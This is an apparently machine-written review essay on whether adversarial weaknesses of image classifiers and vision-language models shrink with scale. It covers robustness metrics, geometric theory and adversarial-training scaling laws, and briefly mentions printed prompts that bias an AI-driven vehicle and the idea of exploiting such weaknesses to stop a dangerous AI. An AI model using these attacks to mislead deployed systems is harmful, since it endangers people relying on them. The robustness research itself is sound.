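# Whether Exploitable Perceptual Weaknesses of AI Systems Persist as Capabilities Scale

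## What a perceptual weakness is and what it means for one to persist

A perceptual weakness is a repeatable error that an AI system makes in reading an image, sound or sensor signal that a person, or a working instrument, would read correctly. Researchers have studied these weaknesses intensively since 2013, mostly in image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Whether the weaknesses fade as AI systems grow matters to anyone who puts such a system in a car. It also bears on the less familiar idea that people might exploit them to stop or hinder a dangerous AI system after other protections have failed.

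The standard example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted its pixels by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. People still see a panda, but the classifier GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture a gibbon with high confidence. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains the case in plain language.

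A year before the panda, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely perceptible changes, chosen to increase a network's error, could make it misclassify pictures it had classified correctly. One network labelled every altered picture in a randomly chosen set "ostrich". The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples, and found that many of them also misled networks that had a different design or were trained on different pictures. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples independently in 2013.

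*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives a recent counterpart to the panda example, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 and a GPT-5-series model all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These are image-and-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. A single picture shows that the weakness still exists in such models, but not how common it is.

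### Four failures that look alike

People speak of "fooling an AI" when they mean at least four different things, and growth could affect each of them differently.

The panda is a deliberately altered input. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with true label $y$, an altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if its distance from $x$ is small and $f(x') \neq y$. This describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer counts. In a targeted attack, the model must give a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand.

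Models also make errors on ordinary inputs. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that many classifiers get wrong. Such errors are a poor guide to what an attacker can do. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right, but far smaller changes chosen for that network reduced its accuracy to 0%. However, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), argue from theory and experiment that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are the same phenomenon, and that progress on one should accompany progress on the other. The distinction is still useful because the tests differ, but it may not be fundamental.

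In sensor spoofing, an attacker feeds a sensor a false physical signal, so the data are wrong before any AI model receives them. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, lists signal spoofing separately from altered images and misleading objects. The model may interpret the false data correctly, so a better model could help only indirectly, for instance by noticing that one sensor contradicts another.

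A model may also treat text in a scene as an instruction. *CHAI* (2025) tested printed prompts on a robotic vehicle controlled by an image-and-language model, and the prompts reliably biased its decisions. This case is only borderline perceptual, because the model reads the words correctly and its mistake is to follow them. It also complicates the question of scale, because a model cannot follow a sign until it is capable enough to read it.

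### Measuring an attack

A perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make to an input. For pictures, researchers usually write it as $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$, which means that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A common choice is 8/255, which lets each pixel move by up to 8 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The limit is meant to keep the change too small to alter what the picture shows, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that even at 8/255 some attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. Real attackers also have no reason to respect such a limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), but they defend the budget because a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail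 under more realistic conditions too.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still gets right when an attacker has altered each one within the stated budget. Random testing is no substitute for this worst-case measure, because an attacker searches for rare failures that random trials are likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Computing robust accuracy exactly would usually mean checking every permitted change to every input, which is infeasible, so researchers run the attacks they have and count the inputs the model still gets right. The true robust accuracy can therefore be lower than the measured figure, but not higher.

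Measured robustness also depends on how the results of different attacks are combined. Suppose one attack fools a model on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half. Robust accuracy is 50% if each attack is scored separately. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring each picture against the attack that works best on it, which gives 0%.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended error. It often does not equal one minus robust accuracy, because studies count successes differently. Some count any error, while others count only a specific error the attacker chose. Carlini and colleagues note that papers also differ on whether the model must have been correct on the original input. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which covers tests of language models' safeguards, adds that studies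 combine repeated attempts at the same goal in ways different enough to undermine comparisons between them.

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), the success rate of a targeted attack depended heavily on the attack's budget and the model. The rate generally rose with the budget, passing 45% on one small model, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, at the larger budgets. On another, Phi-3.5-Vision, it stayed around 2% at every budget. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, so Phi-3.5-Vision may also have misread some of the other 98% of cases.

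Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the target's internals, while a black-box attacker has little or none but may be able to send the model inputs and see its answers. A transfer attack is a black-box attack prepared on one model and used on another, relying on the overlap that Szegedy and colleagues found. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model that withstands white-box attacks will also withstand black-box ones, but a model that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones. When a transfer attack fails on a commercial model, the model may be robust, or the attacker may have prepared the attack on the wrong model.

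### Adversarial training

The best-known remedy is to train the model on attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits, and the error rate under one simple attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on inputs with random noise instead left the error rate at 86% to 90%, so the improvement depended on how the inputs were changed. The model trained on attacked inputs was still confident in its remaining errors, at 81.4% on average.

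Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method in the form that most later work uses:

$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; W(\theta, x, y)$$

Putting the first line into the second gives a minimum over a maximum, hence the name "min-max".

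- $x$ is an input, such as a picture, and $y$ is its correct label.
- $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, in other words the budget.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $W$ is the worst loss that any permitted change can cause on one input.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
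- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the labelled inputs come, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.

In the inner "max", the attacker looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the model's loss on this input the most. The trainer then adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of those worst losses, which is the outer "min". Each adjustment also changes the most harmful $\delta$, so the search has to be repeated throughout training.

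If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no permitted change makes the model misclassify the input. This guarantee does not cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, and computers only approximate the inner maximum. In practice the loss stays well above zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the best 2017 model from Mądry and colleagues was 46% accurate against the strongest attacks in their tests. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, a trade-off that NIST calls inherent.

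### Four kinds of scale, and capability

"Scale" can mean model size, the amount of training data, training compute, or inference compute, which is the computing a model does while answering, for example by reasoning longer. Developers can increase one without the others, so testing a larger model trained on the same data is a different experiment from adding data and keeping the model size fixed. They can also increase inference compute without any new training.

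Capability on ordinary tasks is a fifth, separate property. It usually rises with scale, but robustness may not rise with it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents the intuition that a superintelligence should not be fooled by trivial changes to a picture, and the opposing one that intelligent people still see optical illusions. Standard training gives some reason to doubt that robustness follows from capability. It rewards a model for being right on inputs as they normally occur and, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed, does not specify that the model should resist an attacker. A model can therefore improve on nearly every picture it will encounter, even if changes of a few brightness levels would still make it misread each one.

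Suppose an older model classifies 80% of ordinary pictures correctly and a newer one 95%, while robust accuracy under the same budget is 10% for both. The newer model makes a quarter as many errors on ordinary pictures but is just as vulnerable to attacks within that budget. Real results show a similar but less extreme gap. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy had reached about 100% by 2024, while the best robust accuracy at 8/255 was just above 70%.

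### Old attacks and current ones

We can add one more test to the invented example. Years ago, someone used the older model to attack 100 pictures and saved the results. The newer model reads most of the saved pictures correctly. Then someone prepares a new attack for the newer model.

| Out of 100 pictures | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right when unaltered | 80 | 95 |
| Right on the saved attack | 10 | 85 |
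| Right under the best attack fitted to that model | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate of the best attack, among pictures first read correctly | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 85 of 95 (89.5%) |

The weakness has nearly gone when measured with the saved attack, but the fitted attack shows no change. The fitted attack's success rate rose slightly, only because the newer model had more correct answers that the attack could turn into wrong ones.

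Ren and colleagues found this split in real models. They compared 63 adversarially trained image classifiers, using accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, to measure capability. Capability had a rank correlation of 97.9% with scores on ImageNet-A, but −41.8% with scores under an attack computed afresh for each model at a perturbation size of 8/255. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how ImageNet-A was built from photographs that one particular classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. The set therefore records the errors of a model that others have since overtaken, which helps explain the high correlation. The negative correlation may partly reflect the fact that adversarial training reduces accuracy, and it does not prove that capability makes models weaker.

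ImageNet-A uses unaltered pictures and the fresh attack uses altered ones, so comparing them changes two things at once. AdvGLUE, a language test in the same study, helps separate the two because it is a fixed set of questions that its makers deliberately altered to mislead early language models. Among newer models, AdvGLUE scores correlated with capability at 65.5%, against 61.7% for the original questions, so the fixed set of altered questions worked like an ordinary test.

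Commercial models show a similar effect. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an older transfer attack succeeded about 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, but only 33% and 47% on their GPT-5 successors. A tester with only that attack would report a large improvement. The paper's newer attack was more effective, so the lower figures understate what a current attacker can do. The paper still rates the GPT-5 models as more robust.

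Even the best current attack can miss a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks designed for them, and got past every one with known techniques. Some defences, as OpenAI explains, leave the errors in place and only hide the information an attack needs to find them. So although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed one doesn't prove that there is none.

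Which of the two tests matters depends on who is asking. An engineer protecting a car has to assume that an attacker will use the best attack available. Someone hoping to use a weakness in an emergency would have to prepare beforehand, perhaps without access to the system, so the record of old and transferred attacks is more informative to them.

### Shrink, persist, change character

To support a claim about a trend, tests must vary one named kind of scale while keeping the task, the budget, the attacker's knowledge and effort, and the definition of success the same. Each model should also face the strongest known attack, adapted to that model. This is hard to do with commercial models because, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, developers often update these models without announcing it, so two tests of a model with the same name may be testing different systems.

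Under those conditions, a weakness shrinks if robust accuracy rises with scale by more than the variation between repeated tests of the same model. It persists if robust accuracy stays level or falls. Robust accuracy can also rise for a while and then level off below human accuracy on the same attacked inputs, in which case the weakness persists from that point on. Human accuracy is a better benchmark than 100% because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels.

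A weakness changes character when larger models resist the attacks that worked on smaller ones but fall to a different kind. A single robust-accuracy figure cannot show this change. Researchers need to run at least two kinds of attack on the same range of models and find that, as the models get larger, one kind succeeds less often and the other more often. Altered pixels and written instructions are an obvious pair to compare, because a model that learns to read also becomes open to attacks that use text.

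## Theory: whether such weaknesses are unavoidable

If every possible classifier had to have adversarial examples, no amount of scale could remove them. Several theorems show that adversarial examples are unavoidable, but only for certain kinds of data and certain ways of measuring a change to the input. Other theorems allow for robust classifiers and give the number of training examples or parameters they require. These are more directly relevant to scale, and researchers revised several of them in 2026.

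### Errors in many dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as "Adversarial Spheres". Every input is a point in 500-dimensional space on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network must identify which sphere the point is on. After training on 50 million points, one network classified 20 million new points without an error, but the researchers could still find errors by searching for them. The nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

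The explanation is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. Suppose a model gets 1% of the sphere wrong, and all its errors sit together in a cap around one pole. To cover 1% of the surface, the cap has to stretch almost to the equator, so most points on the sphere are close to it. Any other arrangement brings the errors at least as close on average. This gives a limit:

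$$\bar r \leq O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average distance from a random point to the nearest error, $a$ is the model's accuracy on the sphere (at least 50% but below 100%), and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The term $\Phi^{-1}(a)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction $a$ of the area to its left.

Accuracy is the only property of the model that enters the formula, so on this task scale can help only by reducing ordinary errors, and it helps slowly. At 500 dimensions, ignoring the constant hidden in the $O$, the limit on the distance is about 0.10 for a model with 99% accuracy and 0.21 for one that makes one error in a million. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only about doubles the limit. The limit does not apply to a model with no errors. A simple network well suited to the task reached zero errors with unlimited training data.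 With only a million examples, the same network made no errors in 20 million tests but still had adversarial examples.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for pictures. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each picture is a point in a $d$-dimensional cube. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and draw a random picture from that class. With at least the following probability, the classifier either gets the picture wrong already or would do so after a change of length $r$ or less:

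$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}$$

Length here means straight-line distance. $U$ is the peak density of the class, which is 1 if its pictures are spread evenly over the cube and higher if they cluster. For an evenly spread class and $r = 1$, the probability is 99.97%. A change of length 1 is small, because a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions and the diagonal of its cube is about 55.

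### Why photographs may be different

Real pictures cluster heavily, and clustering quickly weakens the guarantee. If each of the 3,072 numbers stays within half of its range throughout a class, $U$ is at least $2^{3072}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until $r$ reaches about 18, a third of the cube's diagonal. The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the formula gives a probability below zero, and so no guarantee, even for evenly spread pictures. Shafahi and colleagues have a tighter version that can still be informative when a class takes up a tiny part of the cube.

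They also showed that the number of dimensions is not the cause by itself. Enlarging MNIST's handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of four doubles the length of the change needed to fool every possible classifier, but it also doubles the length of the picture itself. Photographs from CIFAR-10 were far easier to attack than enlarged digits with about the same number of dimensions, which they attribute partly to the greater complexity of photographs. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

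Later work estimated how much the geometry limits robustness on real images. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) put the ceiling on robustness for CIFAR-10 above 93.7% at a perturbation size of 8/255, far higher than any trained model has reached. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found lower ceilings after accounting for which images are hard to label. The geometric argument therefore explains little of the weakness of existing classifiers.

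*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in small parts of the space. A stronger form of concentration, which also requires the classes to be well separated, guarantees that one exists. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), checking this for natural images is generally intractable, so theory alone cannot settle whether their adversarial examples are inevitable. Newer inevitability results, such as *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), concern networks with random weights, which training changes.

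### The cost in training data

Even where a robust classifier exists, a model may need many more examples to learn it than to learn an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple two-class case in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each class is a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, and the two centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, at equal distances. In each dimension, the signal from the centre is about 1 and the random noise is about $d^{1/4}$.

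A single training example is enough for 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs. The classifier uses that example as a template, and although the template is mostly noise, the noise largely cancels out over many dimensions. An attacker can prevent this by shifting every dimension slightly in whichever direction the template's noise makes harmful, so that the effects add up. Averaging $n$ examples divides the template's noise by $\sqrt n$. An attacker who may shift each dimension by $\varepsilon$ therefore loses the advantage once $\varepsilon d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ falls below the signal, which happens at roughly

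$$n \approx \varepsilon^2 \sqrt d$$

With 10,000 dimensions and a fixed $\varepsilon$, robust learning needs on the order of 100 times as many examples as ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, any learning algorithm does little better than guessing when under attack, so a larger model cannot make up for missing data in this case.

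The gap depends on the data, however. For inputs made of pure black and white pixels, Schmidt and colleagues showed that rounding each pixel to black or white removes the need for extra examples. That helps explain why robustness came early for handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified nearly all attacked training pictures but only 47% of attacked test pictures, as one would expect from a shortage of data.

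Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whatever changes the attacker may make, as long as the learner knows what those changes are. This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' result because the theorem compares worst cases. It covers the hardest data that a learner could face for a given family of classifiers, and ordinary learning already needs many examples there. Schmidt and colleagues' clouds are unusually easy for ordinary learning, so robust learning can need far more examples by comparison.

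Hanneke and Shaeiri's method trains many robust models on random subsets of the data and combines their predictions by voting. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026), from the previous month, also relies on combining models. The proof assumes that each model makes the fewest possible errors under attack on its subset, which adversarial training only approximates. It guarantees only that the combined model will be nearly as robust as the best classifier in the family, and nobody knows how robust that classifier is on photographs.

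### The universal law of robustness

The best-known result on model size comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure smoothness by a function's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. A small constant means that no small change to the input can shift the output much. For a model $f$ with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions, the law is, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

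$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Classical theory suggests that about $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ examples. According to the law, a smooth fit needs about $nd$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in each example. For a million pictures with 1,000 dimensions each, a smooth fit would therefore need about a billion parameters, compared with about a million for an ordinary fit.

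| Parameters | $nd/p$ | Lowest possible Lipschitz constant (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 32 |
| 100 million | 10 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 1 |

The smallest model can fit the data, but somewhere its output must change about 32 times as fast as its input.

The law has three main assumptions. First, the labels contain some random noise, and the model fits the training data more closely than that noise should allow. Second, the parameters are not astronomically large. Third, the data satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A nearly constant function is unlikely to match random noise. The chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches the noise on all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ different functions. For one of them to match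 the noise, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

Bubeck and Sellke compared this with real data in what they call a "highly speculative" discussion. They guessed that ImageNet photographs have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, and estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks then being trained robustly on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion, so insufficient size alone might explain why no robust model existed yet.

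The law of robustness is the most encouraging theoretical result for those who hope scale will solve the problem, but it shows only that having enough parameters is necessary for robustness, not that it is sufficient. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one family of models stayed non-robust at every size. More data also raises the number of parameters required, so the bound does not change if developers increase data and parameters in proportion. The law also does not apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise in its data.

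The number of parameters the theorems require depends heavily on the assumptions about the data. Peter allowed data with more extreme values than isoperimetry permits. The original law still holds if the model is not too large for its data, but beyond that point the proven requirement for a smooth fit drops from about $nd$ to about $n\sqrt d$. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) dropped the isoperimetry assumption, which removed the factor $d$ and left a requirement of about $n$. In the example with a million pictures, the three requirements are 1 billion, about 32 million and 1 million parameters.

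Other recent work extends the law. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono et al., 2026) applies it to classifiers, which output a label and have no useful Lipschitz constant. The paper replaces that constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest one with a different label, and again finds that a large distance requires about $nd$ parameters. In its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the law's limit on parameter size for two-layer networks, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The limit is still needed for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that break the law.

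### Fragile patterns or flaws of fitting

None of these theorems explains what a network responds to when a small change misleads it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it responds to real patterns in the data that people do not notice. They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

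$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \geq \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, including those that fail the second test.

In their main experiment, the researchers altered correctly labelled pictures until an ordinary classifier got them wrong, then relabelled them to match its answer. A picture of a dog that had been altered until it was classified as a cat, for example, was relabelled "cat". After they had done this to the whole training set, nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the network should have learned nothing useful. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it reached 63.3% accuracy when the new labels were picked at random. It reached 43.7% when they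 were picked by a fixed rule, such as always turning dogs into cats, which consistently paired the features a person could see with the wrong label. Training on the original data gave 95.3%.

The account also explains why attacks transfer between models, because two models trained on similar data will find similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that attacks transferred more often to network designs that had learned more from the relabelled pictures.

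The opposing view is that adversarial examples are flaws in how a network fits its data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such flaws exist, and cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn anything useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that the flaw is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, and an attacker can exploit the interference. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis showed only that adversarial training changed superposition, which leaves open whether superposition causes the weakness there.

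The two views lead to different expectations for larger models. If fragile patterns are the main cause, a larger model with ordinary training should remain vulnerable, because training still rewards using those patterns and the model may be better at finding them. Attacks should also keep transferring between models. If the main cause is too little data, more data should help. If it is superposition, a wider network might have room to keep its features apart, unless it uses that room to store more features. More than one of these causes could operate at once, and the relabelling experiment shows only that fragile patterns are one of them.

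### The objection from human vision

People look at the same photographs as these models, and changes that fool a model rarely fool a person. If geometry made adversarial examples unavoidable for every classifier, they should be unavoidable for people too.

Defenders of the theorems can reply that the results cover points on spheres, or classes that spread widely through a cube, under particular measures of distance, and were never about photographs in general. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), calls the sphere result a warning about geometry, "not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible". This reply is correct, but accepting it means giving up the strong claim that such weaknesses are inevitable. Human vision is then evidence that robust classification of natural images is possible, though not that current training methods can achieve it.

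The comparison somewhat overstates how robust people are. Researchers can compute the worst change for a network whose internals they know, but not for a brain. When people resist attacks made for machines, that resembles a network surviving a transfer attack, one designed against a different system. People are not entirely immune even to these attacks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes tests in which people matched the machine's wrong label more often than chance.

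In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer an explanation for the difference. Starting from random noise, they generated images that a network confidently assigned to a class, then estimated how many dimensions those images varied in. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while natural photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. If the region of images that a network classifies as "cat" extends in almost every direction, any picture is close to it. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had the same problem despite being trained on a massive dataset. Its regions spanned over 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, but even the most robust had regions with far more dimensions than natural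 photographs.

The study uses natural photographs as a proxy for human perception, which probably exaggerates the gap. People also recognize cats in drawings and in photographs with faint noise, so the set of images they see as cats is much larger than the set of cat photographs.

### What theory leaves to experiment

In theory, weaknesses can shrink with scale, particularly if developers use adversarial training and increase both data and parameters. There is much less theoretical reason to expect this from ordinary training, and the theory doesn't predict the robust accuracy of any real model. Even the law of robustness concerns how smoothly a model fits its training data, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new pictures. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between the two an open problem, which *Does Order Matter* (2026) examines. Experimenters therefore have to measure how fast robust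 accuracy rises with each kind of scale, and whether it levels off below human performance.

These theorems also deal only with small changes to an input, so they do not cover sensor spoofing or text that a model takes as an instruction.

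## Training experiments: how robustness grows with model size, data and compute

Researchers have trained hundreds of image classifiers to measure how fast robustness rises with parameters, data and compute. Most of these classifiers were trained adversarially, so the results show how scale affects robustness when developers train for it. The evidence on ordinary training is less complete and comes from a different kind of test.

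### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments, with 238 training runs on CIFAR-10. They fitted their scaling law to networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they used image generators to make up to 100 million more for each of these networks. They also varied the quality of the generated pictures, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is 0 when they match. They trained all the networks adversarially with the usual budget of 8/255, which made each training step take about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

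They then fitted a formula for the loss of a trained model on test pictures:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

$$A = 6.69 \qquad B = 9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28} \qquad E = 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

- $L$ is the loss, which here combines errors on attacked and unaltered pictures.
- $A/N^{0.24}$ is the part of the loss that comes from limited model size, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Halving it takes a network about 18 times as large.
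- $B/D^{0.23}$ is the part that comes from limited data, where $D$ is the number of training pictures. Halving it takes about 20 times as many pictures.
- $E$ is the floor, the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become.
- $F$ is the FID of the generated pictures. Worse pictures have a higher $F$, which raises the floor and makes $B$ smaller, so there is less to gain from adding more of them.

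A second fit converts the loss $L$ into accuracy on attacked pictures, as $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. The table gives the results of both formulas for the team's best model, which has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million pictures, counting repeats, and for two hypothetical models with unlimited size and data.

| | Best model | No limit on size or data | No limit, and perfect pictures |
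|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from model size | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from amount of data | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Total loss | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Predicted robust accuracy | 74% | 84% | 90% |

The best model's measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, was 73.71%. This supports the formula because the team had fitted it to smaller networks and datasets. The agreement is slightly less close than it looks, since the formula predicts accuracy under an attack that needs less compute and usually gives results about one percentage point higher.

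The previous record was about 71%. Part of the improvement came from using compute more efficiently. Earlier record-setting networks were too large for their datasets. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters and more training images beat one with 267 million parameters.

According to the formula, most of the remaining loss is in the floor. Accuracy would level off at about 84% with the best image generator the team had, while the predicted plateau near 90% assumes generated pictures as good as real ones. The plateau also depends on which formula is used. Another formula the team fitted to their experiments has a loss floor of 0.52 with pictures of that quality, which converts to an accuracy of about 87%.

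Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at around 90%, and estimate that a model would need about $10^{30}$ training operations to reach it, even with unlimited perfect data. That much training would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years. The paper's best model used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate extrapolates to nearly a billion times more compute than anyone had tested.

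The target is also very close to the plateau, where a tiny difference in accuracy means an enormous difference in compute. With the published constants, going from 88% to 89% would take roughly a thousand times as much. The estimate is good evidence that scaling this method up is impractical, but the compute actually needed could easily be thousands of times higher or lower.

### Pictures that people also misread

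To find out why the plateau was below 100%, the team ran a small human study. The attacks had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three team members classified these attacked pictures, and then the unaltered versions. They classified about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, a rate about 25% lower than for the unaltered ones. If they had also correctly classified every picture that the model got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

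The team classed 727 of the attacked pictures as invalid because too few raters, including GPT-4, could recognise the labelled object. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the model. The invalid pictures make up 7.3% of the test set. The often-quoted figure that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their labels comes from the human error rate, which is a less strict measure.

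Some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures are invalid because they now show a different object, so no model can reach 100% accuracy except by luck. However, these pictures explain hardly any of the gap between the best model and humans. The model was about 17 points behind the human estimate, and the gap was still 17 points after the team removed the invalid pictures (79.49% against 96.46%). The problem was therefore unsolved even by the standard of human performance.

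The human advantage is probably smaller than 17 points, because people faced only attacks designed for the model, as Bartoldson and colleagues note. GPT-4, which also faced only those attacks, recognised 44% of the pictures that had fooled the best model. The study is also very small, and all three raters worked on the project. The close match between the predicted plateau and the human estimate is suggestive but could be partly a coincidence, since the other formula puts the plateau at 87%.

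### The leaderboard since 2024

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to test the robustness of image classifiers. Its organisers set it up because thousands of papers had appeared on robustness and it was unclear which defences worked. They also invite researchers to submit attacks tailored to particular models, since AutoAttack can overestimate robustness.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 models listed for the 8/255 budget. The top model has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% ordinary accuracy. It uses the same network design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best model and is no larger, and the record for robust accuracy has risen by only about 1.6 points since their paper. None of the 98 models is from after 2024. Researchers may have moved on to other problems, so the lack of newer entries isn't evidence that robustness has reached a ceiling.

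Robust accuracy under AutoAttack has risen by more than 30 points since the 2017 model from Mądry and colleagues, which scores 44%. But even the best model still fails on about a quarter of attacked pictures.

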